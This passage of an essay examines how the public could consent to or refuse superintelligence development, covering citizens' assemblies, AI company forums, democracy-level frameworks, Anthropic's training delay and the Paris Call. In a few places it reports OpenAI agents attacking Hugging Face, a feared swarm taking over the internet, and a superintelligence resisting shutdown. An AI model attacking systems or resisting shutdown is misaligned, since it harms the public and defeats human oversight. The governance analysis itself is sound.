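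Members also had complaints. One looked at the list of tools and asked why the members were there if the county was already using them. Another, Jessica Rhodes, said the facilitators kept steering people away from the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote their own proposals, which the facilitators eventually agreed to print as an appendix. No county employees spoke to the assembly, although it was writing rules for them. The county said it had kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence.

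These are small failings in a well-meant exercise. Much richer and more determined people would try to influence an assembly on superintelligence, and they could do so at any step.

| Step | What the organisers choose | A sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by lot | Whom to invite, what to pay, which traits to balance | Many members already campaign on the issue |
| Briefing | Who writes it and who checks it | Critics of the sponsor did not see it beforehand |
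| Questioning experts | Who picks the experts | Members ask for a witness and don't get one |
| Small groups | Their size, and who moderates them | A few people do most of the talking |
| Vote | The threshold, and whether the ballot is secret | Organisers reword proposals after members agree on them |
| Response | Whether the sponsor must obey, or explain itself, and by when | The sponsor thanks everybody and answers nothing |

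Organisers of a citizens' assembly need to choose carefully which traits to balance. If people who fear AI are keener to attend than people who don't, an assembly can match the country in age and income while its members are still more fearful of AI than the public. Organisers can deal with this by asking about attitudes to AI before they draw lots, and using the answers to balance the assembly.

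The threshold also gives power to whoever frames the proposal. Under Snohomish's 80% rule, just over a fifth of the members could block a recommendation either to ban superintelligence or to allow it, so the framing determines which side needs 80%.

### How far 100 people can stand for a country

Even a perfect lottery produces some sampling error. When opinion is close to evenly split, the 95% margin of error for n members is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n). That is about 10 percentage points for 100 members and 3 points for 1,000. For the 29 people in Snohomish, it would be about 18 points.

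Suppose that 45% of a country would approve of superintelligence after deliberating. An assembly of 100 would still have about a 13% chance of a majority in favour, compared with less than 0.1% for an assembly of 1,000. So a vote of 52 to 48 in a small assembly should not authorise anything dangerous. A government could require at least 60 votes out of 100, or hold three separate assemblies of 100 with different facilitators and witnesses. The chance that all three would wrongly approve is roughly 1 in 400, and if they disagreed, the government would learn that the result depended on who took part.

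The formula assumes that everyone chosen by lottery turns up, but most people don't. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the polling firm YouGov interviewed some 16,000 people in four countries for a forum Meta held in 2023. A third were interested, and 39% of those invited came. If too few young people or men attend, pollsters can give more weight to those who do, but they can't easily correct for a shortage of people who find the subject boring, and those people would bear the risk too.

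### What companies and governments have asked

Meta has run the largest series of such exercises, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In the first, more than 6,000 people in 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality, and the series then moved on to AI. Meta writes in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) that the forums are meant to get public feedback to complement what it hears from experts.

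The method is deliberative polling. People answer a survey, read a briefing, discuss it in small groups, question a panel of experts and then answer the survey again. They don't draft recommendations, so the forum can measure how their opinions change without pushing them towards agreement. Software moderates the online discussions, manages the queue of speakers and prompts people who haven't spoken.

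Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which it ran in 2023 with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, was closer to an unusually open survey than to an assembly, because the participants had no briefing and never met. About 1,000 Americans proposed short principles on a website called Polis and voted on each other's. Anthropic's staff then removed duplicates and adapted the wording to produce a constitution, a document of values and rules that a company uses to train its model. According to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a research model trained on this constitution produced less biased outputs in some areas than a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution.

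| Exercise | People | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 in the US | Principles for a chatbot |
| Meta, October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | How chatbots should behave |
| Meta, October 2024 | Nearly 900 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How AI agents should deal with users |
| Stanford, October 2025 | 202 across the US, and 52 in Colorado | Colorado's AI law |
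| Six companies, November 2025 | 503 in the US and India | What AI agents should be allowed to do |
| Snohomish County, spring 2026 | 29 | The county's own use of AI |
| European Commission, autumn 2026 | About 150 from all 27 EU countries | Democratic resilience, including AI |

No organiser asked these people whether anyone should build the most dangerous systems. The 2024 forum was about how proactive and humanlike an AI agent should be (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025)). The Colorado law covers algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical treatment, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* notes that it doesn't regulate generative AI. The European panel produced 23 recommendations, and The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* lists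 AI as one of many topics, alongside media literacy and crisis preparedness.

The November 2025 forum, which Meta held with Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, came a little closer. Participants were happy for agents to do repetitive, low-risk tasks and wary of letting them do medical or financial ones, but less wary if the user had to approve the final step (Meta, *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*). Outside groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing for balance (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *People Shaping AI*). Participants were not asked about superintelligence, so we can only guess that people who want a human to approve a bank transfer would want one to approve a superintelligence too.

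These exercises have had little visible effect on decisions. One clause from Anthropic's exercise reached a model the company released. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) mentions that Colorado has since repealed and replaced the law that Stanford's participants discussed, but nothing suggests that their deliberations were the reason.

### What people learned, and how their opinions moved

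Meta's 2023 forum included a quiz before and after the weekend. These are the shares who answered two of its five questions correctly:

| Country | How chatbots work: before | After | What "hallucination" means: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 38.2% | 36.5% | 25.3% | 32.7% |
| Germany | 43.9% | 49.4% | 39.5% | 60.0% |
| Spain | 40.5% | 46.8% | 29.1% | 45.5% |
| United States | 29.5% | 37.3% | 34.0% | 49.6% |

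Participants learned, especially the jargon. But after the weekend, more than six in ten American participants still could not pick out an accurate account of how a chatbot works, even though the briefing contained all the answers. Chang and colleagues also found that on questions with a single right answer, scores rose mostly because fewer people chose "don't know". The weekend filled gaps in people's knowledge more than it corrected their mistakes. That is a problem for deliberation about AI, because many people start out believing that chatbots look up their answers in a database.

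Participants spent their time on 38 proposals about matters such as privacy and offensive jokes, where knowing how a language model produces words doesn't help much, so it would be unfair to conclude that deliberation fails. An assembly on superintelligence would need to last longer than a weekend and include a comprehension quiz before the vote.

Opinions moved in AI's favour. The share of people who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 50% to 54% in the United States and from 66% to 75% in Spain. The share who had used a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 percentage points in each country. An AI company paid for the event, which may make some readers suspicious of these results.

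There are some reasons to be less suspicious. An outside committee had vetted the briefing, and one of the statements that gained the most support was a criticism, that chatbots replicate the biases in their training data. The researchers also surveyed 1,108 people who did not deliberate, to separate the forum's effect from other influences. But the figures here are before-and-after changes among participants, without that correction, and people often do a little better on a quiz the second time anyway.

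In Snohomish, some participants changed their minds, in both directions. Hillary Moralez came hoping to stop the county from using AI at all and left thinking it could help with translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who uses AI every day, said he had begun to consider its social effects.

### The citizens who ruled on gene splicing

A group of ordinary residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, once considered whether to allow research that some scientists thought might be catastrophic. In 1976 Harvard was planning a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which involves splicing genes from one organism into another. Critics, including some Harvard biologists, feared that a modified bacterium might escape and start an epidemic. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings, and the city council asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on the riskier experiments for three months and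 later extended the pause. Both universities complied.

The city manager appointed an Experimentation Review Board of residents from outside the field, including a nurse, a structural engineer and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. They spent more than 100 hours on the subject, heard scientists from both sides and staged a long debate between them. In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research, with stricter safeguards than the federal guidelines required. The council made the recommendations law the following month, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

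The board had several advantages over every AI exercise so far. Its members could reject the experiments, the experiments had stopped while they deliberated, and the council they advised could enforce their recommendation. They also chose to let the experiments go ahead, which counts against the idea that frightened laypeople will always forbid a new technology.

The Cambridge board is an imperfect model for decisions about AI. The city manager picked its members, so we can't assume they were a representative sample even of Cambridge. An epidemic would have spread beyond the city, but nobody consulted the people of Boston. The decision looks wise today because no epidemic came, but the board might have made the same decision if the danger had been real. Its members were also reassured that a contaminated laboratory can be sealed.

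### Input and control

Lazar and Pascal consider AI companies' efforts to involve the public respectable, but write that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control." The distinction applies to all of these efforts, because a company that accepts inputs has already set the agenda and chosen where inputs are welcome. Meta asked people how a product it had decided to sell should behave, whereas the Cambridge council asked residents about the laboratory itself.

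The newsletter Obsolete made the same complaint more rudely in its November 2026 reply to Amodei. It called Anthropic's 2023 exercise little more than dressed-up "market research", because Anthropic alone decides whether and how to use the public's input. It also objected that people may suggest changes to the AI but aren't asked whether it should exist. Amodei had said in a February interview that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, but not today, because legislatures are so slow.

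The term "market research" is a bit harsh, because Anthropic published the principles people had voted for and compared them with its own, which companies seldom do with focus group results. But the criticism of who holds the power is correct, and later events support it. A small internal team wrote the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic issued in January 2026, with help from outside experts and the model itself. Landemore points out that the public had no part in it.

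*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) defines six Democracy Levels, which measure how far a process moves from giving the public input to giving it control. The levels are modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The paper's example is a set of rules on persuasion by AI. The right-hand column applies the levels to a dangerous training run instead.

| Level | Who has the power | What it would mean for a dangerous training run |
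|---|---|---|
| L0 | The company or government decides alone | The company starts when it likes |
| L1 | The public advises, when asked, on a question the company picks | An assembly gives its views and the company interprets them |
| L2 | The public's decision takes effect unless the company uses a veto procedure fixed in advance | An assembly sets conditions, and the company must follow the procedure to escape them |
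| L3 | The public's decision binds | An assembly says no and the company stops |
| L4 | A binding process starts automatically under set conditions | Any run above a stated capability triggers an assembly |
| L5 | The public also controls when and how such processes happen | Citizens can change the trigger |

Ovadya and colleagues rate Anthropic's exercise and Meta's forums at L1. Two of the co-authors work at Meta, which makes the low rating for Meta more believable. Meta's Oversight Board, a panel that rules on individual posts, reaches L4 because its rulings bind the company, but it was not designed to represent the public. A process can therefore have power without being representative, and the framework assesses the two separately. Ovadya and colleagues also warn against giving power to a process that is badly informed or easy to manipulate.

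A high level of public control means little if the subject is trivial. The public could have L5 control over a chatbot's sense of humour while the company alone decided whether to train a superintelligence. For existential risk, L4 matters most, since at any lower level the company can avoid a refusal by not asking. Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for giving up power is stronger when a decision burdens third parties, when those people can't opt out, and when the effects are large. A decision that risks extinction meets all three conditions.

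### A council to choose constitutions, and a global assembly

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, the law scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) proposes a People's AI Constitution Council, which would have more power than any of these exercises gave people. It would consist of 100 Americans chosen at random for two-year terms. After a three-month briefing, they would select three constitutions for AI models from candidates submitted by frontier companies, research organisations and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three.

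Frazier chose to work through contracts partly because governments increasingly rely on AI. *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* (Frazier and Reddie, 2026) mentions a legislative office in North Dakota that uses AI to summarise bills and a Los Angeles court that uses it for research and drafting. The council's choice would be binding within federal purchasing and would come up again every two years, which puts it well above L1. Rose, who worked on Meta's forums, sees it as a possible step from public input towards public oversight.

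The council would be a good way to choose the values of government software, but it would do much less about existential risk. Its members would have to pick three constitutions even if they thought that none would make the next model safe, and a company that gave up federal contracts could train whatever it liked. Frazier also assumes that constitutions are very effective at shaping what models do. People who worry about superintelligence fear that this will stop being true, in which case a model might not follow even a good constitution.

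The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government agency, would also have a great deal of influence. It would probably compile and vet the briefing, would assess the candidate constitutions, and could recall the council if AI changed. Industry experts would help write the training materials. Frazier admits that his details may contain fatal flaws, and some look easy to fix. Congress could let the council hire its own advisers and answer "none of these" for models above a certain capability. It could also require companies to get approval before training a model, not only before selling it to the government. These changes would make the council a licensing authority, and the companies would fight it much harder.

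Landemore, a political theorist, wants to consult the whole world, in three stages. First, companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do, and would draft a global constitution within months. Next, people would discuss the draft with one another online. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global citizens' assembly that could amend or replace it. Nobody could enforce the result in court. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but face some consequences for ignoring.

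Landemore's question about what AI should never do would at least let people answer "become superintelligent". The first stage is the problem, because companies with an interest in the answers would ask the questions and their models would summarise the replies. She herself cites an Economist investigation that found models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries. She suggests having several companies' models check each other, which would catch one model's quirks but not a preference that all the companies share.

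### What three governments did with written comments

Governments usually consult the public more simply, by publishing a document and inviting comments. Susan Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, studied three such consultations on AI, which received 510 submissions in Australia, 326 in the United States and 73 in Colombia.

The American consultation was about models that anyone can download, which a developer can't take back if they prove dangerous. Officials asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. The final report did not show how the comments had influenced it. Colombia released its draft plan two days before its consultation opened, gave people just over a week to reply and published the final version six days after the deadline. The ministry said the comments had improved the plan, but its structure and content had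 stayed the same. More than half of the replies came from academics.

Australia did better. It took comments for two months, held 11 round tables and a virtual town hall for 345 people, and published a response that linked public concerns to specific measures, including a temporary group of expert advisers. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems too strict for Australia, since they themselves report that the comments influenced the creation of the advisory group. But their wider criticism holds, because people who write to a ministry about AI mostly follow AI policy already, and 510 submissions from a country of 26 million can't show what the country thinks.

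The quality of public consultations may soon matter for policy on superintelligence. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of the UK Parliament, called for a new AI law. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee recommends prohibitions that extend to developing very powerful systems such as artificial superintelligence, and a public consultation would help to settle the details. If ministers accept this and only invite comments online, they will hear mainly from companies and campaigners. They could hold a citizens' assembly on the same question, which would cost very little by government standards.

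### Whether everyone else is bound

Suppose an assembly of 100 Britons, after three months of study, voted 70 to 30 to allow superintelligence. A woman in Leeds who had never heard of the assembly would have good reason to take its verdict seriously. But it's hard to see how those 70 people could have consented on her behalf, since she didn't choose them and can't remove them. Their vote is evidence of what she might accept if she knew more, which is still hypothetical consent, though based on better data.

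The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that it would be undemocratic for a citizens' assembly to bind people outside it. Its members resemble the public at first, but less so as they learn and change their minds, and everyone else would have to defer to them blindly. Defenders of assemblies can reply that people already defer to juries, though a jury decides one case under laws that an elected parliament made, and anyone it wrongly convicts can appeal. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* adds that deliberation is only one aspect of democracy. People can also fight a decision they oppose through parties, campaigns and protests, none of which an assembly provides on its own.

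Experiments suggest that people who don't take part in an assembly can accept its conclusions under some conditions. Sean Ingham and Ines Levin reported in 2018 that survey respondents' opinions moved towards a deliberating group's conclusions when they learned what those were. "Can the use of minipublics backfire?" (2023), by Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere, reports a survey experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. Compared with an ordinary decision by politicians, an assembly raised political support when the government adopted all its recommendations and lowered it when the government adopted none. A company or ministry that plans to ignore an assembly would therefore do better not to hold one. These studies measured perceived legitimacy, and their respondents were not deciding whether to accept a risk of death.

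A government can avoid most of Lafont's objection by letting everyone vote on what the assembly proposes, as Fort Collins, Colorado, has done. Busy voters can then use the assembly's verdict as a cue, and it comes from people with less to gain than an AI company or a campaign group. In Ireland, 64% of an assembly's members supported access to abortion without restriction as to reason, and 66% of voters agreed in 2018 to repeal the constitutional ban. But voters don't always follow an assembly. In 2024, Irish voters rejected two constitutional changes that grew out of a later assembly, by 68% and 74%, though the government had put them forward in wording the assembly had not chosen.

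## How consent changes the response to the risk, and how it is kept current

A government with public support can impose more burdensome rules on AI, though an assembly's verdict or a referendum result doesn't make AI safer by itself. Public support may also make people more likely to obey the rules, the next government more likely to keep them, and other countries more likely to take the country's promises seriously. Consulting the public also has drawbacks, some of which increase the risk from AI.

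### Getting costly rules adopted and obeyed

Voters in Stockholm came to accept a restriction by living with it. In 2006 the city ran a seven-month trial of a charge for driving into the centre, and about 53% then voted to keep the charge. A year earlier Edinburgh had asked its residents to approve a similar charge without a trial, and 74% voted against it. Comparing two cities can't prove that the trial made the difference, but polls in Stockholm showed support rising as traffic fell.

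A government could pause AI training and lift the pause after a year if people disliked it, but nobody can try out a superintelligence that escapes control. Most people might hardly notice the pause. As Luisa Rodriguez says in 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and people could go on using ChatGPT exactly as they do now.

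There is better evidence that people obey rules they consider legitimate. The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Those who saw the police and courts as legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, even after accounting for how likely they thought they were to get caught. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) ran an experiment in which groups voted on a rule change that made cooperation more attractive, and a computer sometimes overrode the vote. The change produced more cooperation when the group chose it than when the computer imposed it.

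Frontier companies are few and have good lawyers, so penalties probably matter more to them than respect for the rule-maker. SecurityWeek reports that in June 2026 Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with the government's directive, although it did not think the security concern warranted this. Legitimacy may matter more for employees, who could report a secret training run or keep quiet about it. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints a July 2026 letter in which 1,224 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. The signatories would probably cooperate with a public rule of that kind, but signing a letter is much easier than reporting an employer.

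### Making rules last, and binding a country by treaty

An election has already led to the end of one AI rule. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

Referendums have a mixed record of preventing such reversals. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% not to open a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. It has never operated, and Austria still bans nuclear power. Swedes voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, and their parliament set a deadline of 2010. That year, parliament voted by 174 to 172 to allow new reactors to replace old ones. Referendums seem to make reversals slower and more embarrassing, but the evidence that they do more is weak.

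The evidence on treaties is stronger, at least on what happens without domestic consent. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that placed no limits on developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate, where it would have needed a two-thirds majority. But consent doesn't guarantee that a country will stay in a treaty. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 to 2 in 1972, and President George W. Bush withdrew from it thirty years later without asking the Senate.

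Amodei has compared a possible international speed limit on AI research to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles, and thinks it is "just at the edge of what is possible", according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). The second SALT agreement is some evidence that treaties can work without formal consent. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1979 and broadly kept to its limits until President Reagan abandoned them in 1986, although the Senate never approved it. But satellites let each side count the other's missile silos, and a secret training run would be much harder to see. A Chinese government would therefore have to rely more on its guess about what the next American president will do. That guess would be somewhat more favourable if American voters had clearly approved the limits.

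### What it costs to ask

Consultation takes time, and companies keep building in the meantime unless somebody stops them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-talking tree, but adds that governments have "grave powers" and that their slowness is often for the best. Ireland held its abortion referendum in May 2018, 19 months after its assembly on the issue first met. A process that slow could end after the decision it was supposed to govern had already been made.

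The public may also choose badly. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman went ahead three months later, and polls found that a large majority of Americans agreed with him. A public that feared China more than it feared AI might likewise approve a race to superintelligence. Voters can be too cautious as well. In the 1950s and 1960s American towns held hundreds of referendums on adding fluoride to drinking water, and voters rejected it in most of them, although health authorities considered it safe.

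If a country's voters refuse to take the risk, developers may take it somewhere else. Climate policy is a rough comparison, because strict rules in one country can push polluting factories into another. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion (2014) reviewed economists' estimates and found that on average about 14% of the emissions a policy cuts at home reappear abroad, so most of the benefit remains. But with superintelligence, even one developer abroad could cause the catastrophe, so a ban that stopped nearly everyone might only delay it. The delay would still be valuable if researchers or diplomats used it well.

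The US and Chinese governments, which matter most here, have shown little interest in slowing AI development. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, concludes from these responses that a slowdown probably won't happen. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has published a "Plan A" under which the two countries would pause frontier research together for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale. On a smaller scale, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

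Fear can also persuade people to accept emergency powers that outlive the danger. In "Autocratization by Decree" (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. Wars and economic crises prompt emergencies and also damage democracies directly, so the emergency powers may not explain the whole difference. To enforce a ban on superintelligence, a government might want to inspect data centres, track every advanced chip and read researchers' messages. Inspecting data centres seems easy to justify, but a frightened majority might consent to all three, and a later government could use the same powers against its critics.

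### Anthropic's delay as a test of voluntary restraint

Anthropic's recent promises give some idea of how much a company can achieve without public authority. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

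He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety research. He also wrote that society "must have a say in how this technology is used", and that slowing down would give people time for public deliberation. That promise is welcome, but it does not extend to whether companies build the technology.

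By November, Amodei firmly opposed a full stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law that would make companies assess risks, submit to outside testing and slow down at dangerous thresholds. He also announced the six-week pretraining delay in the essay. Anthropic will extend the delay if safety progress falls short, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to improve later ones.

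The AI Futures Project estimated how long these measures would delay dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports a median of only 2 to 3 days for the six-week delay, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic would lose much less than six weeks of progress because its researchers could keep working with the models they already have. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to study waiting periods, including the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

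| Measure | Delay estimated by Lifland | Delay to superintelligence estimated by Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | No estimate |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks to AI that automates AI research, 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60 to 90 days) | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

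These estimates are uncertain, and they don't confirm one another, because both come from the same model. Still, both are far less than an extra year or two. If each day of waiting kept adding 2.1 days of delay, as in the 60-day case, a one-year delay would require a waiting period of nearly six months.

Häggström had already compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50. After the November essay, he decided that he should have written 85 instead of 50 (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The comparison is unkind, and the delay may improve Anthropic's security even if it hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. But Anthropic's present promises would not provide months for a public decision.

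Outsiders also can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when training starts. The company probably did delay something, because it mentioned a delay of more than a month in a securities filing on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Amodei's answer is to have embedded evaluators do the checking, but thezvi reports that companies have not given them quite the employee-like access they offered.

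### What public authority would add

Anthropic hardly needed anyone's permission for its delay, since a patient waiting for a cure has no more right to make the company train a model than to make a drug company start a trial. Other people have more reason to demand a say when competitors agree to slow down together. Antitrust law restricts agreements among rivals to hold back products, because companies can use such agreements to raise prices or keep out newcomers. Amodei therefore wants the US government to grant an exemption. If officials let the companies agree among themselves, a few executives would set the speed of AI development for everyone. Officials could instead set the limits in public and invite objections from smaller companies and customers.

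Public authority could also bind companies that don't want to slow down. Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. Even companies willing to slow down have a reason to break that commitment. Rodriguez describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. The testers said they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's safety framework says it might relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

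Amodei agrees that self-regulation isn't enough. He wants the government to be able to block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland replies that contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of measuring risk is so poor, but he would still rather give this power to the government than trust the companies. His position seems right. If voters had approved the power beforehand, with rules on appeals and publication, a company would find it harder to dismiss an order as a political attack. But that approval shouldn't shield a careless company from liability if the government lets it proceed. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for carelessness even when they comply with AI laws.

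### The Paris Call and Guterres's deadline

On 9 November 2026, President Macron of France gathered about 50 political leaders, company heads, researchers and other experts in Paris and online. He wrote afterwards that he had secured commitments from everyone, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). The resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has fewer signatories. The German report *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The UK, Japan and Sierra Leone are not on that list, although their leaders took part. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* does count Japan as an early supporter. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten companies signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI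 and Mistral, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

The signatories promised to share warnings about serious incidents and publish safety test results in a common public collection, with sensitive details removed. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers also promised to have a way to shut their systems down. A collection of comparable test results would help voters as well as officials. But the text isn't binding, and the Canadian law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau told Global News that such agreements will never work without regulators to follow up on them.

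The six countries have about 140 million people, less than 2% of humanity, and there is no sign that any of their governments asked the public first. That hardly matters for promises this modest, because governments often issue joint statements and this one takes nothing away from anybody. A binding treaty that closed laboratories or permitted a dangerous project would need much more public consent.

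António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wants many more countries involved. At a summit in Barbados two weeks later, he asked member states to develop a "globally inclusive" framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, "within the next year" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (Head Topics, *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*). His term ends at New Year, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline.

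Guterres has requested a framework, but so far nobody has agreed to its terms. Trump has called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", and the American companies' September agreement relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'* reports that Guterres said a serious summit must include governments, companies, scientists and civil society. Campaign groups can speak for people whom governments ignore, but like companies and scientists, they are unelected. The framework could include the public more directly by requiring each state to hold a national assembly or a parliamentary vote before accepting binding terms. That would probably take longer than a year. States could agree on incident reporting and testing within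 Guterres's deadline and leave the terms for any dangerous project until after the assemblies or votes.

### When an old answer stops counting

Medical researchers have to tell trial volunteers about important new findings. In 2002, researchers stopped part of the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study of hormone therapy, because women taking the hormones had more breast cancer, heart attacks and strokes. They told more than 16,000 participants to stop taking their pills. The women had given valid consent years earlier, but that consent couldn't justify continuing once the researchers knew more.

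Consent to an AI project can lapse in the same way. Suppose that voters allow a company to train a model that writes software, and the model turns out to be able to design viruses, which they never agreed to. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face was a different kind of new evidence, because it changed what people could reasonably believe about models that already existed. Consent also lapses if a developer breaks a condition. If voters had approved a training run because evaluators would have full access, and the company then restricted that access, the run would no longer be the one they had approved.

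New evidence can weaken a refusal too. If researchers found a reliable way to control superhuman systems, people who had voted no because nobody could control such systems would deserve another vote. Otherwise the government would be enforcing an objection its citizens no longer held.

Consent goes out of date as the electorate changes, even if nothing else does. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson calculated from life expectancy tables that most adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and argued that every law should expire after that time. Nineteen years would be far too long for permission to train an AI model, but it might be a reasonable upper limit for a ban, since by then most of the people living under the ban would never have agreed to it.

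### Expiry dates, triggers and the right to withdraw

An expiry date forces somebody to decide again, but not necessarily the public. In 2005, 55.7% of Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops. Parliament has extended it repeatedly without another referendum. Renewal can also become a formality. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades.

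Permission to build AI and restrictions on building it should expire differently. If permission lapses during a political deadlock, developers lose time, but if a restriction lapses, they could take a step that nobody can reverse. A law could therefore end permission automatically on its expiry date but keep a restriction in force for a short, fixed period while people vote on it. Emergency powers to search or monitor people should end automatically even if the restriction continues.

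A law also needs triggers, events that force a new decision before the expiry date.

| Event | Permission to train a dangerous model | Ban on training it |
|---|---|---|
| A model passes a stated capability level | Stops until a new vote | Continues |
| Inspectors find that the developer broke a condition | Stops at once, with a right of appeal | Continues |
| Researchers demonstrate reliable control | Continues | New vote within six months |
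| A rival country starts a similar project | New vote | New vote |
| The expiry date passes | Ends | Continues for up to 90 days while people vote |

Someone other than the developer has to decide whether an event has happened. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. He may well mean it, but the company would be judging its own case. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out it was wrong.

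Volunteers can leave a medical trial at any time. The equivalent for a whole population is the power to change its mind and make the developer stop. This power is very valuable while engineers can still switch the system off, but some decisions can't be reversed. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, other people can copy them, and the public can't get the copies back by voting. A superintelligence that resists shutdown would be worse, because it could also stop people from acting on a new decision.

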